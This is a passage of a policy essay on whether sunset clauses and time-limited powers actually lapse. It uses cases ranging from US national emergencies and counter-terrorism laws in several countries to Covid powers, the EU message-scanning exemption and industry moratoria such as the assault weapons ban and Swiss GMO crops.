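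The expiry dates did much less to make the government disclose what it was doing. Congress extended section 215 four times without any public account of the phone records programme, and reform came only after a leak. Section 702 raised a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when Cotton and Warner asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days. Wyden read their letter into the congressional record on 30 April, six weeks before the expiry date. The order that allows the collection to continue was still secret in early December.

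## Do emergency and counter-terrorism powers end on time?

Section 702 lapsed because Congress had to vote to keep it. A US president can renew a national emergency without a vote in Congress, and presidents have done so about 800 times since 1979 and let only five lapse. Powers that depend on a legislature's vote have a more mixed record. Canada's parliament let two counter-terrorism powers lapse in 2007, while France's parliament made several of its own permanent. Britain, France and the United States had all ended their main Covid emergency powers by 2023.

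### How a US national emergency ends

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to deal with emergencies that nobody had ended. Little writes for the History website that a Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four outdated ones still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared during the banking crisis of 1933. The act ended those four and made any new emergency expire after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

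An emergency declaration lets the president use powers in other laws. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 of these powers, including those to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to take over communications facilities. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions.

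Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional, and Congress then changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress therefore needs two thirds of each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The act also requires both chambers to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored that duty for more than forty years.

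### What happened to 91 emergencies

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that 48 national emergencies were in force in March 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 that presidents had declared by 24 June 2026, with the status of each.

| Status on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Revoked by a president | 32 |
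| Lapsed without renewal | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Renewed within the past year, or less than a year old | 47 |
| Over a year old, with no renewal or ending listed | 6 |

The six unclear cases all date from 2024 or 2025, and notices for related emergencies may have renewed some of them. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) added another emergency in August.

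Of the 47 emergencies clearly in force, 24 were more than eleven years old and ten dated from 2001 or earlier. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian students took US embassy staff hostage. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the 2001 attacks. The reason given in the official notice was that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

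If presidents renewed each emergency every year until its recorded end, the Brennan Center's dates imply about 800 renewals and five lapses, a renewal rate of more than 99%. Still, 38 of the 91 emergencies (42%) have ended, mostly because presidents revoked them rather than letting them expire.

Even the five emergencies that lapsed are weak evidence that expiry dates end powers. A 1980 emergency over Iran lapsed after Carter had already lifted its restrictions, and the separate emergency over Iran from 1979 continued. Another, on Russian uranium, lapsed in 2013, but Barack Obama had declared a new one covering the same property a year earlier. Two of Trump's emergencies from 2020, on critical minerals and the power grid, lapsed under Joe Biden, but Trump made a new declaration about the grid in August 2026. Only the swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed simply because the crisis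 had passed.

Revocation didn't always end the policy either. At least ten of the 32 revoked emergencies ended through an order that also created or changed another emergency on a related subject. In 2002, for example, Bush revoked the emergency over the Taliban and covered the group under a broader emergency on terrorism.

An emergency can also stay in force after it has lost its main purpose. In 2025 Trump declared the US trade deficit an emergency so that he could impose tariffs on most countries. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the economic powers act did not allow the tariffs, and Trump ended them, but he renewed the emergency in March. An emergency declared to protect an Iraqi development fund lost its main provisions in 2014 but is also still in force.

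Some experts call the yearly renewals a formality, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). The renewals may also reflect agreement between the president and Congress. Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and Congress has often told presidents to use the economic powers act for that purpose. Before 2023, Congress had never tried to end an emergency that relied on the act. Legislators who support sanctions have little reason to oppose renewing an emergency, even one over a decades-old dispute.

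### Export controls that outlived their law

Presidents have also used emergency powers to keep enforcing rules after Congress let the underlying law expire. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government restrict exports of civilian goods with military uses. Congress repeatedly failed to renew the act before it expired, and each time the president declared an emergency and ordered the export rules to continue. The Brennan Center lists six of these declarations, one each in 1983, 1984, 1990 and 2001 and two in 1994.

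The 1983 emergency lasted 67 days, until Congress revived the act. The 2001 emergency had supported the controls for 17 years without a break when Congress replaced most of the act in August 2018, putting a permanent export law into the annual defence bill. Trump still renewed the emergency in August 2025. Casey and Wilhelm of the Congressional Research Service noted in a 2022 chart that emergency authority still supported some controls related to weapons of mass destruction, which helps explain the renewal.

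Legally, a lapse would have let exporters ship any goods that no other law restricted. In practice, they faced much the same rules whether or not Congress acted, so opponents of the controls gained little from a lapse and supporters had little reason to hurry. A deadline for Congress to renew a law is much weaker if the president can use another power to reach the same result.

### Counter-terrorism laws in four countries

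Molloy and colleagues cite a 2010 international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws extremely rarely expire. Britain's experience since 1974 mostly supports this finding. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar suspects from Great Britain.

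The act was due to lapse after six months. Parliament instead renewed it, passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and replaced it with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000. One important power, to bar suspects from Great Britain, did lapse in 1998, when the government left it out of the annual renewal.

After the 2001 attacks, Britain's Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, under a power that had to be renewed periodically. That power ended in 2005, mainly because the country's highest court had ruled that it violated human rights. Parliament replaced it with control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet, and in 2011 replaced those with a somewhat milder version. It extended the milder powers for five years in 2016 and again in 2021.

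A different British power lapsed completely the year after Finn's study appeared. In 2006 Parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, but the higher limit needed regular renewal. A new government let it expire in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. This was easier to do because 14 days was still twice as long as police could hold suspects under the temporary act of 1974.

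France ended its state of emergency but kept much of what it allowed. The government declared the emergency during the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Under a 1955 law, it could last only 12 days unless parliament voted to extend it. Parliament did so six times, and the emergency ended on 1 November 2017. While it was in force, the authorities could search homes and confine people to their homes without first asking a judge.

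As the emergency ended, a new law added milder versions of several of these powers to ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's permission to search a home, for example. The new law's main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed that date to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent.

Canada's parliament was more willing to let powers expire. In 2001 it created investigative hearings, in which a judge could make people answer questions about terrorism, and preventive arrest, which let police hold someone briefly to stop an attack. Both were due to expire in early 2007 unless the House of Commons and the Senate each voted to keep them.

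The Commons voted against renewal by 159 to 124. The minority Conservative government wanted to keep the powers, but most Liberals voted to let them expire, even though their party had created them when it was in government. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and brought both powers back in 2013 with a new expiry date. In 2019, under a Liberal government, parliament repealed the power to hold investigative hearings.

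In 2003, Australia's parliament gave its security agency, ASIO, the power to question people about terrorism and detain them for questioning, with a three-year limit. It extended the powers in 2006, for ten years, and again in 2014, 2018 and 2019. In 2020, parliament abolished the detention power, which ASIO had never used, but widened the questioning power to cover espionage and foreign interference. It also lowered the minimum age for questioning in terrorism cases from 16 to 14.

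Finn's conclusion is therefore more accurate for whole laws than for individual powers. All four countries kept most of their counter-terrorism powers in some form, but Britain, Canada and Australia each dropped at least one. Agencies had rarely used some of the powers that ended. By 2007, Canadian authorities had sought only one investigative hearing and made no preventive arrests. American agencies had also made little use of the "lone wolf" provision, which lapsed in 2020.

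Finn also argues that counting repeals is the wrong way to judge sunset clauses, because a clause can succeed by giving legislators better information and a chance to debate. British renewals often failed that test too. Molloy and colleagues report that only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, in 2006. Four members of the House of Lords spoke in a 2003 debate on indefinite detention, including the minister proposing renewal. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year extension of the powers that replaced control orders.

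### Covid powers

If emergency powers persist because frightened legislators pass them quickly and then get used to them, Covid powers should have persisted too. Molloy and colleagues find that Covid laws closely resemble other emergency laws. In both cases, governments asked for sweeping powers against an unpredictable threat, and legislators had little time or information. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in about four days in March 2020, and Scotland passed its equivalent in one.

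The British act was due to expire after two years, and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary provisions. It voted to keep them each time. The first debate was limited to 90 minutes, and Britain's equality commission complained that the government's reports gave too little detail about how officials had used the powers. Yet most of the temporary provisions expired on schedule in March 2022. Ministers had ended some early and extended a few for another six months. A count of the six-monthly votes alone would therefore miss that most of the provisions ended on time.

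Although the act has expired, a minister could still order another lockdown in England under a public health law from 1984, which has no end date. Ministers used that law to impose most of the earlier lockdown rules, which have since ended.

France's parliament had recently made counter-terrorism powers permanent, but it let its Covid powers expire. In March 2020 it created a state of health emergency, which let the government close businesses and restrict movement. It extended the emergency system more than once before letting it end in July 2022. Ireland's main Covid powers were due to end in November 2020 but were also extended, and ended in 2022.

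In the United States, Trump declared a Covid emergency in March 2020 and Biden kept renewing it. Biden planned to end it on 11 May 2023, but Congress passed a resolution ending it sooner, which he signed on 10 April. This is the only one of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended.

When Hungary's Covid emergency ended, the government kept similar powers by declaring a new emergency over the war in Ukraine. In May 2022, shortly before the Covid emergency was due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government immediately declared one, which let it go on ruling by decree, and parliament extended it repeatedly.

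These cases refute the claim that emergency powers never end, though they do not show how many of the world's Covid powers did. Covid restrictions affected nearly everyone, and most people could tell when the danger had fallen. Counter-terrorism powers directly affect far fewer people, and a government can always argue that the powers are the reason no attack has happened.

### Does it matter who has to renew?

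| Power | Who had to renew it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | President | Five of 91 lapsed |
| UK temporary terrorism acts | Parliament | Made permanent in 2000, without the power to bar suspects |
| UK 28-day detention | Parliament | Lapsed in 2011 |
| French state of emergency | Parliament | Ended in 2017, with milder powers later made permanent |
| Canadian investigative hearings | Parliament | Lapsed in 2007, revived in 2013, repealed in 2019 |
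| Australian questioning and detention | Parliament | Questioning kept and widened, detention abolished in 2020 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Parliament | Mostly lapsed in 2022 |
| French health emergency | Parliament | Lapsed in 2022 |

Lapses are much more common where a legislature has to vote on renewal. However, most US national emergencies involve sanctions on foreigners, while most of the other powers in the table restrict people at home. Sanctions might last just as long if Congress had to renew them. Cases where the president and Congress disagreed, or where the renewal rule changed, are better evidence of the vote's effect.

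In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall after Congress had refused to provide it. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval to continue, it would have ended, because a majority against it in either chamber would have been enough. Biden ended it in January 2021, and Trump declared it again four years later.

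Trump had less freedom in August 2025, when he took control of the police in Washington, D.C. The law he used limited this control to 30 days unless Congress extended it. According to Goitein, Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act, although none of the 137 emergency powers covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the takeover, and it lapsed in September. The lapse changed less than it might have, because the mayor had already ordered continued cooperation with federal officers and National Guard troops stayed under other powers.

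Pennsylvania comes closest to a natural experiment because it changed its rule partway through an emergency. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, declared an emergency over opioid overdoses in January 2018 and kept renewing it every 90 days. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that emergencies would end after 21 days unless the legislature extended them. When the opioid emergency next came up for renewal, in August, the Republican legislature declined to extend it. It lapsed even though overdoses were still killing about 5,000 Pennsylvanians a year.

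Requiring a legislature's approval therefore seems to make a lapse more likely, but mainly when legislators disagree with the executive. A Democratic legislature might well have extended Wolf's emergency. In Hungary, the government's party held two thirds of the seats, so needing parliament's approval did little to restrain the government.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start limiting the president's emergency powers. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes a plan with short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by the courts. Diamond notes that Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him when they take control of Congress in January.

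Approval votes could also become routine. If Congress had to renew more than forty emergencies a year, it would probably put most of them in a single bill, as Alabama's legislators once voted on 200 agencies in three hours. Congress could avoid this by requiring approval only for emergencies that affect people inside the United States and letting the president renew ordinary sanctions. But that could give presidents a reason to describe a domestic policy as a response to a foreign threat, as Trump did with tariffs.

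## What happens to time-limited ordinary laws outside the United States?

Britain and some German states have renewed ordinary laws in batches, and Britain kept a few "temporary" statutes in force for decades this way. Laws that come up for renewal individually have a more mixed record. Most of the temporary laws in a large Israeli study expired. In April 2026 the European Union let companies' permission to scan private messages lapse, then restored it within four months.

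### Israel's temporary laws

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes a study of temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Such laws made up 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, and 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired. "Most" could mean only slightly more than half, but even that refutes the claim that legislatures nearly always renew such laws. The finding is weaker evidence about contested laws, because some temporary laws serve minor purposes and can end without anyone losing out. For example, Shomrim's *The political turmoil* mentions a temporary provision that allowed hunting permits to thin out Israel's crows.

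Israel's best-known temporary laws have lasted much longer. In 2003 the Knesset barred most West Bank and Gaza Palestinians married to Israelis from living with their spouses in Israel. The law was meant to last a year, but the Knesset kept renewing it until July 2021, when a renewal vote tied 59 to 59 and the law lapsed. Officials largely kept withholding permits until the Knesset passed it again eight months later. Shomrim also describes a 2011 provision that lets local authorities charge residents a security levy. When it came up for another extension, the legislator Yulia Malinovsky told colleagues they might as well make it permanent and stop pretending.

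Israel also has an unusual rule that automatically extends laws that are due to expire around an election. In June 2022 the Knesset voted down a renewal of the regulations that apply much of Israeli law to settlers in the West Bank. The regulations were due to expire at the end of the month, but the Knesset dissolved itself first, which kept them in force. The next Knesset renewed them.

Bar-Siman-Tov also found that the Knesset's use of temporary laws differs significantly from the theory that they serve as experiments. A high rate of expiry therefore doesn't show that legislators were letting failed laws lapse.

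### The EU's permission to scan private messages

Some email and messaging companies scan their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. They usually compare a digital fingerprint of each image with a database of known material, and some also use AI to look for new images or for adults grooming children. In December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover these services, which put the scanning in legal doubt. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption, due to end in August 2024, while it negotiated a permanent law. It had not agreed on the permanent law by that date, so it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

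In December 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to extend the exemption for another two years. The extension needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council accepted the Commission's text without changes, but the Parliament wanted a shorter extension that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The talks broke down on 16 March 2026 because members of the Parliament insisted on changing the exemption's scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026).

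| Vote in the European Parliament, 2026 | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March: narrower extension to August 2027 | 458 | 103 | Became the Parliament's position |
| 26 March: Commission's extension to April 2028 | 228 | 311 | Failed, so the exemption lapsed |
| 9 July: motion to reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | Fell short of the majority required |

At least 230 of the members who had backed the narrower extension (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026) did not vote for the Commission's version two weeks later. The exemption therefore lapsed even though a large majority of the Parliament wanted to continue it in some form.

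The permission returned through a change of procedure. The Council adopted its own position on 2 July and sent it to the Parliament for a second reading, where a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, present or not, votes to reject or amend it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the exemption, explains in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that more than 100 members missed the vote, held at the last full session before the summer break. It points out that each absence in effect helped the Council. More members voted to reject the text than voted against rejection, but the motion fell at least 46 votes short of an absolute majority.

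In March, opponents of the exemption needed only to outvote its supporters, but by July absences also counted in the exemption's favor. The EU's exemption came back under this rule even though most of the members who took a side wanted to reject it. The voting rule also decided the outcome for the American health insurance credits, which lapsed despite majority support because the Senate required 60 votes.

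Opponents did win one change, which made the renewed exemption narrower than the one that had lapsed. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". More members voted for than against amendments to stop companies from scanning for grooming or for previously unknown images, but the amendments again fell short of an absolute majority.

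It is less clear how much changed between April and July. In Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised to "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services despite the lapse. Facebook had been more cautious during the gap before the first exemption, when it switched off some of its scanning in the EU. As with the American cyber law, companies have less reason to stop relying on a permission if they expect lawmakers to restore it soon.

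The expiry dates also did not produce a clear evaluation. In 2023 the Commission reported that it did not have enough data to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, partly because the companies' figures were hard to compare. The EU still extended the exemption the next year. The 2026 law requires companies to report their error rates and users' complaints on a standard form, which should make the next review easier.

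The new exemption runs to 3 April 2028. Negotiators on a permanent law have provisionally left out encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), and are due to meet again on 8 December. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament still insists that scanning be limited to specific targets and approved by a judge, while the Commission and the Council disagree. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, told CyberInsider (2026) that restoring the exemption could reduce the pressure to settle the matter. That seems likely for the Council, which already has most of what it wants until 2028.

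### Britain's annual renewal acts

From the nineteenth century until around 1970, Britain's Parliament regularly passed an Expiring Laws Continuance Act to keep temporary statutes from expiring. Each Act listed the statutes in a schedule and extended them together, usually for a year.

One of these statutes was the Ballot Act of 1872, which introduced the secret ballot. It was due to end after 1880, but Parliament renewed it every year until 1918, when it made the secret ballot permanent. Another was a 1919 act that extended wartime controls on foreigners into peacetime for a year. Parliament also renewed it every year until the Immigration Act 1971 replaced it. Counting each expiry date separately gives more than eighty renewals for these two laws, but few of them involved a serious decision about whether the law should continue.

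Members could still object each year by proposing to remove a statute from the list. They used this to debate the Commonwealth Immigrants Act of 1962, whose main controls on immigration from Britain's former colonies were temporary. The Labour Party had voted against the act in opposition. When it came to power in October 1964, it could have ended the controls by leaving them off the list. Instead, it renewed them the following month, because restricting immigration had become popular and the party no longer wanted to fight over it.

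This suggests that bundling isn't the only thing that keeps temporary laws alive. Labour had the votes, an easy procedure and a recent record of opposition, but still chose to renew the law. Bundling mattered more for statutes like the Ballot Act, where little was left to decide.

### Expiry dates for nearly every rule

Some German states went further and set a general time limit, typically five years, for both laws and regulations. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) looked at nine other countries and found that only US states had anything as comprehensive, and most of those states applied the limits to agencies rather than rules. Elsewhere, legislatures were increasingly adding end dates to individual laws, usually because they were unsure what a law would do or needed votes for a controversial bill.

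Hesse is one of the German states that adopted general time limits, and it now renews laws in batches. In September 2025 its parliament held the second reading of a government bill to extend a group of expiring rules, amend some of them and change the law on the state's audit court (Hessischer Landtag 2025). Legislators who objected to one of the rules first had to find it in the package. Texas avoids this problem by requiring a separate bill for each agency.

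Australia applies automatic expiry to regulations and similar instruments made under its national laws, but not to the laws themselves. Each instrument expires about ten years after it is registered unless it is exempt or the government defers the date. To keep a regulation, the responsible minister or agency usually remakes it, and either house of parliament can then strike down the new version. Molloy and colleagues report that an official review found the system effective overall and proposed some corrections, which led to amendments in 2018. The first expiry dates had come only in 2015, so the reviewers had little experience to judge by.

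The Australian system is easier to run than the German one because a minister can remake a regulation without a vote in parliament, but this also weakens the deadline. The officials who wrote a regulation often advise on whether to keep it, much as American energy regulators decide whether to extend their own rules.

### Who has to prove that a rule is needed?

An expiry date is supposed to put the burden of proof on a rule's supporters, as Florida's House committee did with trucking. But when Jantz and Veit (2010) compared experience in the United States, Australia, Switzerland and Germany in *Sunset Legislation and Better Regulation*, they found that the reviewing body's staff frequently had to prove that a rule was unnecessary, according to the notes in Stiftung Familienunternehmen's *Literaturverzeichnis* (2026).

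One explanation, from Wegrich and colleagues, is that every rule was once government policy, so it already has supporters in a ministry, a specialist agency and the groups that benefit from it. These supporters know the subject well, and an approaching expiry date gives them a reason to organise. Officials who want less regulation in general have to deal with hundreds of rules and have few natural allies on any one of them.

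The reviews tend to favour supporters too, because reviewers mostly ask whether a rule achieves its aim. A workplace safety rule that prevents a few accidents will pass this test even if it costs employers a lot. Wegrich and colleagues therefore recommended that reviewers always consider costs too. They concluded that expiry and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation, but they based this on earlier research and a survey of how countries use the clauses, not on a count of which rules survived.

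Even a good evaluation may not reach the people who vote on renewal. Switzerland often requires officials to evaluate a law without setting a date for it to end. The country's federal audit office, the Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, found that about 80% of the reports were written mainly for the executive, and only 7% went to parliament. Officials used them mostly to improve how they carried out the law and to account for their work. Those uses are worthwhile, but legislators deciding whether to renew an expiring law would need to see the evidence themselves.

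### Britain's plan to let EU law expire

Britain's most ambitious attempt to make many laws expire at once never took effect. When Britain left the EU, it kept thousands of EU rules in domestic law so that they would not all lapse immediately. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which most of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep or replace them. The bill exempted Acts of Parliament and allowed ministers to postpone the expiry of particular rules until June 2026.

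Officials first had to find the rules. The government's public list grew from about 2,400 in June 2022 to about 4,800 by May 2023, and covered subjects such as food safety, paid holidays and chemicals. Critics warned that an important protection could lapse because nobody had noticed that it rested on EU law. The risk is smaller in Australia, where instruments have to be on a public register, so officials know which ones are about to expire.

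In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dropped the automatic expiry date and replaced it with a list of about 600 rules to repeal by name. She said departments had been focusing on which laws to preserve instead of how to improve them. Parliament passed the revised bill in June. The list included about one in eight of the rules identified by then, and many of those listed were already obsolete. The unlisted rules stayed in force with no general expiry date.

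Badenoch had supported the aim of the original bill, so her explanation is good evidence of how a mass deadline changes officials' priorities. People will blame officials if a useful rule lapses, but nobody is likely to complain if they keep a mediocre one, so the safest course is to renew everything that might still matter.

The workload also encourages states to renew laws in batches. If a state has 1,000 laws and each expires after five years, it has to review 200 a year. A typical American agency review took 500 hours in Stephens's survey, so at that rate the work would occupy about 60 people full-time. A ten-year limit would halve that number, but a state that won't pay for 30 reviewers will still renew most laws in a batch.

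Bulk expiry therefore works best on rules that nobody uses, because they disappear unless someone acts to save them. For rules that people still rely on, it mostly creates paperwork. *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* (2026), a study from Stiftung Familienunternehmen, a German foundation that represents family businesses, proposes reviewing existing rules in packages, in order of priority, and publishing every evaluation date and result online. Publication would at least reveal which rules a government had renewed without evaluating them. Legislators would still not have time to debate hundreds of rules, so they would have to choose a few that deserved a separate vote.

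## Do time-limited bans and moratoria on industry and technology expire?

Legislatures have let several restrictions on private business expire. The US ban on some assault weapons ended in 2004, federal security rules for chemical plants in 2023, and New York's limits on permits for cryptocurrency mining in 2024. But Switzerland has extended its ban on growing genetically modified crops five times. Moratoria that protect an industry from taxes or safety rules have mostly been renewed, though one worldwide moratorium lapsed in March 2026. US duties on unfairly cheap imports, the largest set of comparable cases, suggest that renewal depends heavily on whether anyone asks for it.

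### The assault weapons ban

The 1994 ban outlawed 19 types of semi-automatic weapon and the sale of large magazines. Opponents first tried to repeal it. The National Rifle Association (NRA) led an effort that got a repeal through the House two years later, according to its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2004). The Senate did not pass the repeal, so the ban stayed in force.

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another ten years. As The Washington Times (2004) reported, supporters had attached the extension to a Republican bill that would have shielded gun makers and dealers from some lawsuits. The NRA badly wanted that bill, so the ban's supporters could hope that Republicans would accept the extension to pass it. Instead, the NRA gave up the bill. Senators who disliked the lawsuit shield joined those who disliked the ban, and the Senate rejected the combined bill 90 to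 8, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Senate GOP drops gun bill*.

Attaching a renewal to another bill works only if opponents want that bill more than they dislike the renewal. Legislators can't put off a spending bill for long without shutting down the government, but they could delay the lawsuit shield, which Congress passed the following year without the ban.

A senator who supported the ban complained in the Congressional Record (2004) that Senate leaders would not allow another vote and that House leaders refused to act. George W. Bush had promised in his 2000 campaign to renew the ban, but he did not press Congress to do it. CBS News reported that the NRA was content with his position. A renewal bill would have forced him to anger either many gun owners by signing it or police groups by vetoing it. No such bill reached him before the ban expired on 13 September 2004.

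The ban probably ended only because it had an expiry date. Opponents would have struggled to get a repeal through a Senate in which 52 members had just voted to keep it.

The lapse made some famous weapons legal to buy again, including AK-47s, Uzis and TEC-9s (Democracy Now!, *Assault Weapons Ban Ends Today*, 2004). Gun makers had already got around the ban with nearly identical models, so its end changed the market less than it might have. The Violence Policy Center's *Senate-Passed Assault Weapons “Ban” Will Do Little* (2004) called the law "a ban in name only" for this reason. The center wanted a much stronger law, and supporters may have fought less hard for a law they thought barely worked. The House passed a new ban in 2022, by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate never voted on it. Some states still have their own bans.

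### Security rules for chemical plants

After 2006, the federal government required plants that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to report them. The plants at highest risk of a terrorist attack, about 3,300 by 2023, also had to write security plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) checked these plants against 18 standards, including ones for fences, training and staff background checks.

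In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules for two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the bill's supporters tried to bring it up in the Senate on 26 July, but Rand Paul, who would later hold up the cyber law, objected. The Senate then left for its recess, and the rules lapsed on 28 July.

Paul argued that the rules burdened business, kept new companies out of the market and duplicated other programmes. The last point was partly true. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the rules with eight other programmes and found some overlap with six of them. But it also found that exemptions left some plants with weaker oversight. Congress could have fixed both problems by rewriting the rules.

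Many of the regulated companies wanted to keep the rules. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes the National Association of Chemical Distributors complaining that the lapse left plants to face security threats "on their own". One likely reason is that a plant can keep its fences and cameras without the federal programme but can't check job applicants against the government's terrorist watch list. CISA estimated that each month of the lapse stopped 160 inspections and the vetting of 9,000 people, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023).

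The CFATS lapse took effect immediately. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* says the agency can no longer make plants carry out even the security plans it had already approved. Under Section 702, by contrast, existing court approvals kept surveillance going after the law expired.

More than three years later, the rules are still not in force. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that 89 million people lived or worked near a plant with high-risk chemicals in 2025. It recommends that the government offer voluntary options for vetting staff, which would restore one part of the programme without the old requirements.

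Congress has kept reviving the cyber law, even though Paul has also blocked a long renewal of that law. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities are among the industries still lobbying for it. The cyber law protects companies from lawsuits, while the chemical rules mostly cost them money, so even chemical companies that supported the rules could have had less reason to keep lobbying once the rules expired. That could explain why Congress has revived the cyber law but not the chemical rules, though two laws are too few to show it. Congressional leaders may instead have considered cyber attacks more urgent.

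### New York's pause on cryptocurrency mining permits

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies rely on "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winners earn new coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so this process, called mining, uses a lot of electricity, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains. Some mining companies in New York had begun to power their computers with their own gas-fired plants.

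In November 2022 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new and renewed air permits for fossil fuel plants that power cryptocurrency mining (Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants—for now* (2022)). Environmental groups had wanted the law and the industry had opposed it. The moratorium was narrow, because miners using other power sources could carry on as before.

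The state was supposed to use the pause to study mining's effects on the environment. According to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), the study was due in November 2023, a year before the moratorium ended, which would have given legislators time to read it before deciding what to do. A month before the expiry date, the state still had not finished it.

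New York's moratorium on bitcoin mining lapsed on 22 November 2024. Bitcoin was reaching record prices that month, and Kim reported in *New York’s ban on bitcoin mining is set to expire* that companies hoped to reopen their plants. The moratorium expired when miners had the most to gain from its end and legislators had no official evidence on which to base a renewal.

A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in 2025 would revive the moratorium until one year after the state completes the study, replacing the fixed end date with a conditional sunset. The moratorium could then not end before the study is finished, but the state could extend it indefinitely by never finishing the study.

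The moratorium and its end seem to have made little difference to existing plants. E&E News' *NY lawmakers launch effort to clamp down on crypto mining* reports that two mining companies are operating on expired air permits. Under a state law on administrative procedure, an old permit stays valid while the state considers a renewal, provided the company applied in time.

### Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops

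Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in November 2005. It covers commercial farming but not field trials or the sale of such crops as food or animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Parliament has extended it to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030.

Both houses have backed extensions by wide margins. The National Council, the lower house, approved the extension to 2025 by 144 votes to 27. In March 2025 it approved the current one by 153 to 42 (Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025)). In June, nobody in the upper house voted against it and two members abstained (Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025)).

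The official reasons for extending the moratorium have changed over time. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council asked for three more years to develop the science. By 2015 it wanted time to work out how farmers could grow modified and ordinary crops without mixing them, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. Parliament then asked for a plan by mid-2024 for approving crops made with newer gene-editing methods, which change a plant's DNA more precisely, but the Council missed that deadline. AgroPages reported that a parliamentary committee proposed another extension, partly because expiry would leave a "legal vacuum".

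The vacuum would not have been complete, because anyone selling genetically modified organisms in Switzerland needs a federal licence. Each of these reasons concerned work the government had not finished, and a government that expects another extension is in less of a hurry to finish. New York's study was also late, but its moratorium lapsed anyway. Unfinished work doesn't force legislators to renew a ban, though it gives them a reason if they already want to.

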